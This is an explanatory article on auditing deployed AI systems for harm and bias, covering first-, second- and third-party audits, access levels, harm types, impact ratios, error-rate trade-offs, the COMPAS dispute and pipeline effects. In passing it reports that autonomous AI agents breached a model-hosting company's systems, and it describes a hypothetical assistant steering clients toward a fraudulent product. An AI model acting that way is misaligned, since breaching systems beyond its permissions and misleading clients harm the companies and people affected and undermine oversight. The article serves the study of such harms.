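# Auditing Deployed AI Systems for Harm and Bias: Research Frameworks and Industry Practice

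## What is an audit of a whole AI system, and who carries it out?

Companies and public agencies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a mortgage, a welfare payment or a place in a care programme. In an AI audit, someone examines such a system against stated criteria and reports the findings. An auditor looking for harm and bias checks whether the system leaves people worse off, and whether it harms some groups more than others. Employees of AI companies, consultants, academics, journalists and regulators all carry out such audits, but they often mean different things by "audit".

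*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition describes software, but a system-level audit also covers the data, the thresholds, the screens that staff look at, the business rules and the people who act on the output, because these also affect what happens to someone such as a job applicant. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that modern AI systems usually contain several models, in a pipeline that runs from data collection to downstream decisions.

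### One job application, from advertisement to offer

A hypothetical warehouse company uses screening software to help hire shift supervisors. It buys the software from a vendor, the firm that builds and sells it. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the software to make decisions about people.

The process starts on an advertising platform, where an algorithm selects which users see the job advertisement. People who never see it don't apply, and they don't appear in the company's hiring records. Those who do apply fill in an online form, which rejects anyone who ticks "no" beside weekend shifts. A manager wrote that rule, and it involves no machine learning. A model then scores each remaining application from 0 to 100, based on patterns in past data about which supervisors stayed longer than a year. The company advances everyone who scores above 70. When recruiters cannot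 keep up in a busy month, it raises the threshold to 80, so an applicant who scored 74 and advanced in March would be rejected in April with the same answers. A recruiter sees the remaining applicants as a ranked list and phones them from the top until the interview slots run out. A manager interviews them and makes an offer.

A model-level evaluation runs a file of applications through the model and compares the scores of groups such as men and women. This tests one step of the system. The comparison is the same whether the threshold is 70 or 80, and it leaves out people who never saw the advertisement or were screened out by the form. An auditor of the whole system would want to know who saw the advertisement, whom the weekend rule removed, who scored above and below the threshold in force that month, whether recruiters ever looked below the top of the list, and who got the job.

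*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction errors" for the mistake of judging a whole from one of its parts. The paper is about the safety and security of the companies that build the most capable AI, but the same mistake can occur in warehouse hiring. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) borrows a comparison from environmental studies, in which a power plant produces electricity reliably and passes ordinary quality checks while its pollution does harm.

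A wider audit is harder to carry out. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that an auditor may need access from several organisations at once. In the warehouse example, the platform holds the advertising data, the vendor holds the model and the deployer holds the hiring records. Few auditors can count on getting access to all of these, so it matters a good deal whether an audit report lists the steps it left out.

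### Harm and bias in ordinary terms

Harm means that the system leaves someone worse off, such as a capable applicant who misses out on a job or a patient who acts on wrong information. Bias means that the system systematically treats one group worse than another, even if nobody intends it. A single odd rejection is weak evidence for or against bias, so auditors collect many cases.

Harm and bias often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A screening tool that scored people at random would treat men and women alike and still be a bad way to choose supervisors. Sometimes an audit finds both. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa described a test of what chatbots tell people about abortion law in each US state. The answers were right about 78% of the time on average, but only 44% for North Dakota,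 compared with 99% for Vermont. A wrong answer may harm anyone who relies on it, and people in states with stricter laws were more likely to get one. In hiring, auditors commonly measure bias with one number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

### What separates an audit from a benchmark, an assessment or a certificate

*Auditing AI* (2026), by Aidinoff, Armstrong and nine colleagues writing as the Marquand House Collective, defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation" of the core claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor therefore needs something to audit against, such as a vendor's claim that its product reduces bias, a legal standard, or what the public may reasonably expect. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, adds that an auditor delivers findings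 to the organisation under audit, the public, a regulator or a court. The recipients decide what to do with those findings. Diakopoulos stresses that an audit produces information and does not by itself hold anyone to account.

People use several related terms interchangeably. In *Assessing AI*, Bogen (2025) blames this habit for mismatched expectations among companies, lawmakers and campaigners.

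A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which developers compare models. An auditor may use one as evidence, but it covers only the model, and a developer can tune a product to score well on it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in laboratory tests but exceeded them on the road.

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to bring out bad behaviour. Bogen points out that organisers who want to discover unforeseen harms need a broad mix of testers who are free to explore, while those who want to know whether a particular safeguard holds need specialists. A successful attack shows that a failure can happen, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary users run into it.

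In an impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a system might affect and how, usually for its own planning. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes this from an external audit on the grounds that an effective audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. It also requires the auditor to have formal access to the system. Both conditions make sense for an audit that customers or regulators will rely on, but they seem too strict as a definition of auditing in general. They would exclude much well-known work by journalists and academics, who test systems without permission and often publish measurements without a verdict.

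Certification is more a product of auditing than an alternative to it. A body examines a system, or how a company manages its systems, and issues a certificate if what it examined meets a standard. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European rules, counts regulatory inspection and certification together as one of five types of audit.

"Assurance" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In its narrow sense, it is an auditor's formal statement, at a stated level of confidence, that a claim or control meets a criterion. Kim and colleagues use it more broadly, for a constructive review of both process and results throughout a system's life. They use "audit" for an examination of results, mostly after deployment and mostly to find fault. Other researchers call both kinds of review audits.

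### Where the term comes from

Some of the confusion arises because the word "audit" has two origins. Accountants have long audited books, but the AI audit comes mainly from a method that social scientists developed to detect discrimination. Metaxa traces it to the civil rights era of the 1960s, while *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who studied racial discrimination in housing in the 1970s. Researchers sent testers of different races, with matching stories, to ask for the same flat or the same job. In the postal version, they sent employers equivalent résumés, one from an "Emily" and one from a "Lakisha", and compared the replies. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a gap in replies pointed to the name as the cause.

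By the 2010s researchers were applying such tests to software. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google advertisements were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record beside Black-sounding names than beside white-sounding ones, according to lecture slides by Penn HCI, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. A year later Sandvig and colleagues proposed "algorithm audits" of internet platforms and sketched five designs, from reading the code to recruiting crowds of paid users as testers. They opened with the much older example of SABRE, a flight-booking system owned by American Airlines that favoured the airline's own flights in its listings. The company's president told Congress that it had built the system for that purpose.

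Housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so no single landlord mattered much, whereas an audit of a search engine focuses on one company. Sandvig and colleagues expected powerful corporate opposition to such audits. Metaxa also contrasts them with tax and financial audits, where the subject must hand over its records. AI auditors typically work from outside the company and without its consent. The term "audit" also covers many reviews that companies now commission, which use documents and interviews and look more like financial audits.

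### First, second and third parties

In a first-party audit, staff at the organisation that builds or runs the system audit it themselves. They can see a great deal and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public seldom learns what they find. One exception came in 2018, when news broke that Amazon had dropped an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that the algorithm discriminated against women.

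In a second-party audit, an outside firm or team works under contract to the audited organisation or to whoever funds the work. The consultancy ORCAA audited the hiring-software vendor HireVue on these terms. A third-party auditor works without a contract. The news organisation ProPublica did this when it analysed a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people, of whom 56 had taken part in an audit. Twelve had worked as first parties, 16 as second parties and 11 as third parties, with some people in more than one role.

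Sources differ on what counts as a second-party or third-party audit. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Brundage and colleagues use the term for auditors whom the audited company may be paying. In its draft guidance on auditing management systems, ISO (2025), the international standards body, defines second-party audits as those an organisation conducts on its suppliers and third-party audits as those conducted by certifiers.

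The hiring-software company pymetrics advertised a peer-reviewed "third-party audit" of its product, and many researchers objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Whether the auditor has a contract with the company seems a better test of independence, since a contract can determine who chooses the systems to examine, who sets the questions, and who decides what to publish, which are the criteria Bogen uses. Critics accused HireVue, for example, of misrepresenting its audit's results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. A contract does not make the findings wrong, and Bogen allows that narrow work with little independence can still be useful, but readers should know that the contract exists.

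### How much the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only feed inputs to a system and observe the outputs. Grey-box access adds some documents, logs or internals. White-box access includes the code, the model and the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) instead puts code, training data and documents in a separate category called "outside-the-box" access.

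*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model can check whether someone tampered with its training data. The advice firm can review logs and instructions but cannot inspect the model's internals. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs, so it must infer the cause with less confidence.

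The table shows the usual pattern. It largely follows Vadlamani and colleagues, with auditor types sorted by contract and the deployer's position taken from Dehghantanha and Homayoun.

| Who audits | Type | Usual access | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's staff | First-party | White-box | Training data, code, internal tests |
| Deployer's staff | First-party | Grey-box | Logs, settings, records of decisions |
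| Audit firm under contract | Second-party | Grey-box | Documents, tests under agreed conditions |
| Regulator | Third-party | Grey- or white-box with legal powers, otherwise black-box | Company records, system documents |
| Researchers, journalists, campaign groups | Third-party | Black-box | Test inputs and the system's responses |
| Users and applicants | Third-party | Black-box | Their own experience |

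More queries and computing power can help an auditor more than deeper access to a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with varying gaps between two groups' average predictions, then trained neural networks to estimate each gap, as an auditor would. Extra queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the models' inner layers did. But access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. The models were tiny and the data synthetic, so the finding is suggestive at best for a commercial hiring product.

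How much access an auditor has is also separate from how much of the system the audit covers. An auditor with white-box access to the vendor's model but without the deployer's threshold can examine how applicants are scored but cannot tell who got an interview. Outsiders who send matched applications through the whole process can measure who gets a call back, but they cannot tell which step caused a gap. Casper and colleagues similarly note that black-box testing hides a system's components.

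Conditions can also limit access that sounds generous. Autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### Before and after deployment

An audit before deployment can prevent harm. Raji and colleagues designed their internal audit for this stage, when a company can still abandon a product. They object that external audits usually happen after a system has hurt people. But outsiders can examine an unreleased system only if the company invites them or the law gives them the right.

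An audit before deployment relies on guesses about how the system will be used. Those guesses can be wrong, because applicants change how they write once they learn what scores well, and a tool built for one job ends up screening for another. An audit after deployment examines what the system actually did, whether the auditor comes once after a complaint, returns on a schedule or monitors continuously. Its findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes the model or the software around it, and they want audit reports to state the conditions under which their findings hold. For the warehouse company, one such condition would be the score threshold. An audit from March, when the threshold was 70, does not show who passes in April at a threshold of 80. The next audit may be months away. New York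 City's hiring law, Local Law 144, for example, requires a bias audit once a year.

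## What counts as harm or bias, and how is it measured?

Even an auditor with full access has to decide what to look for. The impact ratio measures only some kinds of harm, and an auditor who starts with the numbers that are easiest to calculate will probably miss the others. It makes more sense to start with the harms and then ask which numbers, if any, measure them.

### Five kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms they describe into five types. It counts only "adverse lived experiences" as harms, so by this definition a biased model that nobody uses has not yet caused harm.

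Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources in areas such as employment, housing, credit and health care. An applicant for a warehouse job who never gets a call loses an opportunity. Customers lose money directly when a pricing algorithm shows them a higher price than others see for the same product.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which speech-recognition software had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People whose speech such software misrecognizes have described changing how they talk to get a clear response, which is work that other users don't have to do.

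Representational harm occurs when a system's output demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a social group. An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles", for example, disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. A face classifier that recognises only two genders mislabels non-binary people and gives them no chance to describe themselves. The arrest-record advertisements that Latanya Sweeney found beside Black-sounding names also caused representational harm, because they were insulting even if no employer saw them.

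Interpersonal harm covers damage to relationships between people, and to a person's privacy, well-being or control over their own life. In one case from the review, a woman had left a controlling man, but he kept appearing where she was, and one day her car's air conditioning turned off while she was driving. She called customer support and learned that a second person was using the car's app, which may well have been working exactly as its designers intended.

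Societal harm builds up across many people and systems, so an auditor often has no single incident to investigate. Examples include misinformation, the loss of whole categories of work, and the energy and water that computing consumes.

The types overlap, and about 80% of the articles in the review described more than one. If a video-interview tool mistranscribes an applicant's speech because of her accent, she gets worse service, and she may also miss out on the job if the error lowers her score. An auditor can use the list to think of harms to check for, but it has gaps. Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on academic work with a Western outlook, and they warn that any taxonomy can divert attention from harms it omits.

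### From a property of the system to a harm

An AI system's logs contain evidence about the system but don't record harms to people, such as a lost career, so someone has to connect the two. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes this connection with a chain of terms from safety engineering.

The chain starts with an attribute, an observable property of the system or one of its parts. A measure assigns a number to the attribute, and a criterion sets the acceptable limit. When the attribute goes beyond that limit, the system is in a hazardous state, a condition that could lead to people experiencing harm.

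In the warehouse example, the attribute might be how the company distributes interviews between men and women. The measure is the impact ratio, and the criterion is a ratio of at least 0.8. If the ratio is 0.7, the hazard is that women systematically get fewer interviews. The harm is that a woman who would have run the night shift well stays in a worse-paid job. A hazard does not always lead to harm. If the company cancelled the vacancy and hired nobody, the ratio would still be 0.7, but no woman would have missed out on a job because of it.

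Rismani and colleagues applied this scheme to 791 measures from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023. Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, and 87.5% of those assessed a model or its output. Only about 27% of all the measures came with an explicit criterion, so anyone using the others would have to judge for themselves how bad a result was. The researchers also found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm users experienced.

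That last finding matters most for auditing because it means the link between the usual measurements and actual harm rests largely on plausible reasoning. In hiring, the reasoning takes few steps, since an applicant whom the company does not interview will not get the job. It takes many more for a measure such as the share of offensive sentences a language model produces in a test. The researchers assigned the categories themselves and acknowledge some subjectivity, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

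### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures of bias need no information about who deserved what. For each group, the auditor calculates

selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

and then

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

Both measures capture allocative harm because they show how a system distributes an opportunity. Neither accounts for applicants' qualifications. This is useful when the records of who is qualified are biased, but it means an auditor cannot tell from a low ratio why the gap exists. The auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and companies often lack that information.

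Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, regardless of the employer's intent. Rismani and colleagues call the rule a heuristic. Exact equality is rarely feasible, so practitioners need some threshold, and 0.8 is a convenient one.

With small numbers the ratio can easily mislead. Suppose that 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women advance to an interview. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.7. If one more woman had advanced, it would have been 0.8. Auditors therefore also test whether chance could explain the gap, usually by dividing the difference between the two rates by the amount that such differences typically vary at random:

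z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people assessed, and r is the selection rate for both groups together. If the groups had the same chance of selection, z would be more than about 1.96 from zero less than 5% of the time. For the 40 applicants, z is just under 1, so chance could easily explain the difference. With the same two rates and 2,000 applicants in each group, z is 9.6, which would almost never happen by chance.

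The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If 50% of 2,000 men and 45% of 2,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.9, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the difference is statistically significant, with a z of about 3.2. Readers of a report need both figures, because the ratio describes the size of the gap and z describes how surprising it would be if only chance were at work.

The result also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a screening test, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold commonly used to flag adverse impact. But the test rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so a woman is five times as likely to fail it.

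The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines may not last much longer. On 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in an opinion that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still face adverse impact claims, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

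The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In July the National Law Review reported that the agency planned final action in November 2026, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Auditors can still calculate an impact ratio if the guidelines are rescinded, but the 0.8 limit may lose much of its authority in federal hiring cases.

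### Error rates, precision and calibration

Selection rates do not measure whether the system's decisions were correct. To check that, an auditor needs to know the actual outcomes, such as who was ill or who committed another crime. Each person the system flagged is then a true or false positive, and each person it did not flag is a true or false negative. "Flagged" here means identified as having whatever the system looks for, good or bad.

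| Measure | How to calculate it for one group | What a gap between groups means |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ all people who are not true cases | The system wrongly flags more of one group's members |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ all true cases | The system misses more of one group's true cases |
| Precision | True positives ÷ all people flagged | A flag is weaker evidence about members of one group |
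| Calibration | At each score, true cases ÷ people with that score | The same score means a different level of risk |

The type of error that causes more harm depends on the decision. In a criminal court, a false positive may keep someone in jail who would not have committed another crime. In hiring, where the system looks for good candidates, a false negative is usually more harmful because a capable person does not get an interview. The same is true in a health programme, where a false negative means a sick patient misses out on care. These are all allocative harms. When a voice assistant fails to recognise someone's speech, the false negative rate measures quality of service instead.

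So an auditor cannot infer the harm from the formula. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman et al. (2023) reached the same conclusion about image-labeling software. They found no one-to-one match between types of harm and ways of measuring them, and added that reducing one type can conflict with reducing another. An audit report should therefore name the harm each number represents.

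The warehouse company can see how the supervisors it hired have performed, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so it cannot calculate the actual false negative rate. This is one good reason for hiring audits to rely on selection rates, despite their weaknesses.

### Why a system cannot satisfy every measure

Usually no system can do well on all of these measures at once. For example, a tool might check two groups of 1,000 people for some condition, with a precision of 0.8 and a detection rate of 80% of true cases in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who have the condition, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

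In group A, 500 people have the condition and 500 don't. The tool flags 500 people, 400 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the condition, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, 200 people have the condition and 800 don't. The tool flags 200 people, 160 of them correctly, so it wrongly flags 40 of the 800 people without the condition, a false positive rate of 5%. The tool's precision and detection rate are both 80% in each group, but a person without the condition is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B.

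Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate and PPV is the precision. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, at least one of the two error rates must differ between them, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Short of that, better engineering can reduce the number of errors but cannot remove the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates.

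### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind the argument over the court tool that ProPublica analysed, the best-known dispute about bias in an AI system. The tool, COMPAS, comes from the company Northpointe and scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compares the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest as reoffending. Its counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants and give these results:

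| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates, both of which favoured white defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool had similar precision for both groups, so a flag meant much the same whatever the defendant's race. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

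Both sides' calculations were correct. Because the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a tool with equal precision for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates. Equalising the error rates would have made precision unequal instead. If COMPAS had had the same error rates in both groups as ProPublica found for all defendants together, about 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives, about 67% of flagged Black defendants would have reoffended, compared with 56% of flagged white defendants. A judge would then have seen the same label on defendants with different risks of reoffending.

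Vadlamani and colleagues attribute the dispute to a failure to specify the audit. Nobody had decided in advance which measure COMPAS had to satisfy, so two analyses of the same data could reach opposite conclusions. That seems right, but it leaves open which measure a court should specify. Chouldechova argues that fairness is an ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the choice of measure depends on how people use the score.

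Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. If the two penalties differ by a year in jail, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in jail on average than white defendants. The false positive rate is therefore hard to ignore in decisions about jail, because it tracks a penalty on people who would not have reoffended. Some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a false positive may benefit the person. Chouldechova leaves out equal flagging rates across groups, which she finds hard to justify for predicting crime, though they may suit hiring or university admissions.

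Some critics said that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in COMPAS's error rates at a higher threshold too. The tool was also less well calibrated by sex than by race. Of the women it rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Anyone who read the label the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the women's risk of reoffending.

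Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error in ProPublica's data that had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error distorts precision, so the precision figures of 63% and 59% are not reliable as absolute levels. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, on which ProPublica based its main charge.

### Rare events

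When a system looks for something rare, most of its alarms can be false even if it is very accurate. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people are true cases, as might happen when a child-welfare agency screens families for the most serious abuse. Suppose also that a detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it catches 90% of true cases, and 95% specificity, meaning it clears 95% of everyone else.

Out of 100,000 people, 300 are cases, and the detector catches 270 of them. It also raises false alarms for 4,985 (5%) of the other 99,700 people. Only 270 of its 5,255 alarms, about 5%, are correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise this product as 95% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.7% accurate.

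COMPAS had a milder version of this problem. Violent reoffending was much less common in Broward County than reoffending in general, and ProPublica found that only 20% of the tool's predictions of violence were correct.

Auditors of such systems should report precision at the base rate the deployer faces. A vendor's test file may contain equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and about 95% of the same detector's alarms on that file would be correct. The consequences of an alarm also matter. Nineteen false alarms for every true one may be tolerable if an alarm only leads an experienced caseworker to read a file, but plainly not if it leads officials to remove a child from home or stop a family's benefits.

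Rare events also make it hard to compare groups. A minority group of 2,000 people would contain about six true cases, so each case the detector missed would raise the group's false negative rate by about 17 percentage points. Finding no significant gap in such data would be very weak evidence that the detector's error rates are similar across groups.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Error rates, precision and calibration all treat the recorded outcome as the truth. In the COMPAS data, that outcome is a new arrest, which depends on both who commits crimes and where the police patrol. An arrest is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of what its users care about.

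Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Costs were in the billing data, and sicker people do tend to cost more. But the proxy did serious damage because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

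The researchers calculated that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital had tried the change at the time, but the calculation shows how much can depend on the choice of target.

An ordinary fairness test could easily have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the model was well calibrated for cost, the outcome it predicted. The bias appeared only when the auditors compared the scores with the patients' actual health.

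The warehouse model also uses a proxy, since the company treats a stay of more than a year as the sign of a good supervisor. If women had tended to leave because one manager gave them the worst shifts, the model would learn to give lower scores to women who would have done the job well. Its predictions of who stays could still be equally accurate for both sexes. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to name each proxy, explain why it represents the real goal, and record who chose it and what alternatives they considered. An auditor can ask for this without access to the code. This documentation takes little work, and it would have revealed the problem with the health-care algorithm.

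### Harms that resist measurement

Some harms lack good measures. Among their 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found none for technology-facilitated violence or for cultural, political or broader economic harm. The measures of societal harm covered energy use and emissions, or how well people could understand a system. Only 6.7% of all the measures concerned quality of service.

Harms can go unmeasured for several reasons. The car app in the stalking case made no wrong prediction for an auditor to count. Demeaning images can hurt people who never report it. Other harms build up slowly, but researchers usually measure at a single moment. Rismani and colleagues found almost no attention to time in the papers they reviewed, apart from a few studies that tracked energy use and emissions. None of the papers explained how its measures could support long-term monitoring. To cover such harms,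 auditors have to use other kinds of evidence, each with its own weaknesses.

Interviews can uncover harms that nobody thought to test for. In one study that Shelby and colleagues cite, a woman described getting advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage and having no way to tell the app to stop. An auditor who saw only the company's data might have recorded those advertisements as well targeted. But a few dozen interviews cannot show how common an experience is. Questionnaires reach more people, and about 17% of the measures in Rismani and colleagues' review rely on what users report. These reports are hard to interpret, because people may trust a system that fails them or resent one that treats them correctly.

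Complaints and appeals show where a process goes wrong for people with a stake in it. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest that auditors also look at who bears the burden of errors. A welfare office may save money by using a system while claimants spend weeks collecting documents to prove it wrong. Auditors can also check whether people who appeal reach an official with the power to change the decision. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that a system is harmless, because people may not know, for example, that software rejected their job application.

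Incident reports have a similar limit. They can establish that a harm happened, but not its rate unless someone also knows how many people used the system without trouble, and usually only the company does. Vadlamani and colleagues regard reports from users as a form of audit in their own right, because everyday use turns up failures that controlled tests miss.

Vadlamani and colleagues recommend measuring the broadest effects with longitudinal analysis, which follows them over months or years. The company may have replaced the system before the results arrive, and researchers may struggle to separate the system's effects from everything else that changed in the meantime. But some harms can't be detected without it. If women in the area hear that the warehouse rarely interviews them, many will stop applying. The few who still apply may be unusually well qualified and do as well as the men,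 so the company's impact ratio could improve every year while fewer and fewer women work there.

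## Why can a system be unfair when its parts pass their tests?

The warehouse company could test its scoring model correctly, find an impact ratio well above 0.8, and still hire far fewer women than men. A gap that looks tolerable at one step can grow, shrink or reverse by the time the company hires someone.

### Small gaps multiply

Suppose a company screens applicants with a model and then a telephone interview. Each stage passes 50% of the group A applicants who reach it and 42% of those in group B, so each has an impact ratio of 0.84 and satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 50% × 50% = 25% of group A pass both stages, compared with 42% × 42% = 17.6% of group B. The impact ratio for the whole process is therefore about 0.71, which fails the rule. A third stage with the same pass rates would lower it to 0.59.

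The ratio for a sequence is the product of the ratios at each stage, provided that the auditor calculates each one among the people who reached that stage, so gaps can also cancel out. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a company with 90 applicants from a majority group and 10 from a minority, equally qualified on average, which interviews 20 people and hires two. If minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview, they get five of the 20. If the company then hires minority interviewees at a third of the majority's rate, it will hire 1.8 majority and 0.2 minority applicants on average, which is 2% of each group. An auditor who saw only the interviews would report a strong bias in favour of the minority, and one who saw only the hiring decisions would report a strong bias against it.

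Many fairness tests cover only qualified people, so their results depend on what counts as "qualified" at each stage. Bower and colleagues point out that someone may have the skills for a job but a poor résumé, perhaps because nobody showed them how to write one. Suppose there are 100 capable people in each group, and 80 in group A and 50 in group B have a polished résumé. The first stage passes everyone with a polished résumé, and the second selects half of the capable people who remain. Each stage treats the groups equally under its own definition of "qualified", but the company hires 40% of the capable people in group A and 25% of those in group B, a ratio of 0.63.

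### Fair parts in an unfair whole

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves more general results, mostly using a definition called individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of each outcome. For example, two equally qualified people should be about equally likely to see a job advertisement.

Dwork and Ilvento's main example is an advertising platform with one free slot on a page. Suppose, for illustration, that a recruiter bids for each of two equally qualified people 80% of the time. A grocery service bids for the first person 60% of the time and for the second 10% of the time, because the first is much more likely to buy groceries, and it always outbids the recruiter. The first person sees the job advertisement only when the recruiter bids and the grocery service doesn't, which happens 40% × 80% = 32% of the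 time. For the second person it is 90% × 80% = 72%. The platform is unfair even though each advertiser is fair by the standards of its own task. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two nontrivial tasks, some pair of individually fair classifiers becomes unfair in this kind of competition, whatever rule the platform uses to choose between them.

A second theorem covers cases where one success is enough, such as getting into at least one college. Even if every college is fair and every student applies to the same ones, the chance of getting in somewhere can be unfair. Group averages can mislead here too. If everyone in one group has a 75% chance at each college, while half of another group has a 100% chance and the other half 50%, both groups average 75% for one application. With two applications, the first group's average rises to 93.75% and the second's only to 87.5%. Dwork and Ilvento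 regard this gap as a technicality, since everyone's chances have moved closer together, but an auditor comparing group averages would still report it.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components individually cannot reliably show whether the whole system is fair. Their theorems show that fair parts can combine into an unfair system, but not how often this happens. It does seem to happen in advertising, where Lambrecht and Tucker had earlier found that a gender-neutral campaign could reach men and women unevenly because other advertisers wanted some people's attention more. As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento propose that the platform pick one advertiser at random and let only that advertiser decide whether to use the slot. This keeps the system fair but leaves more slots empty.

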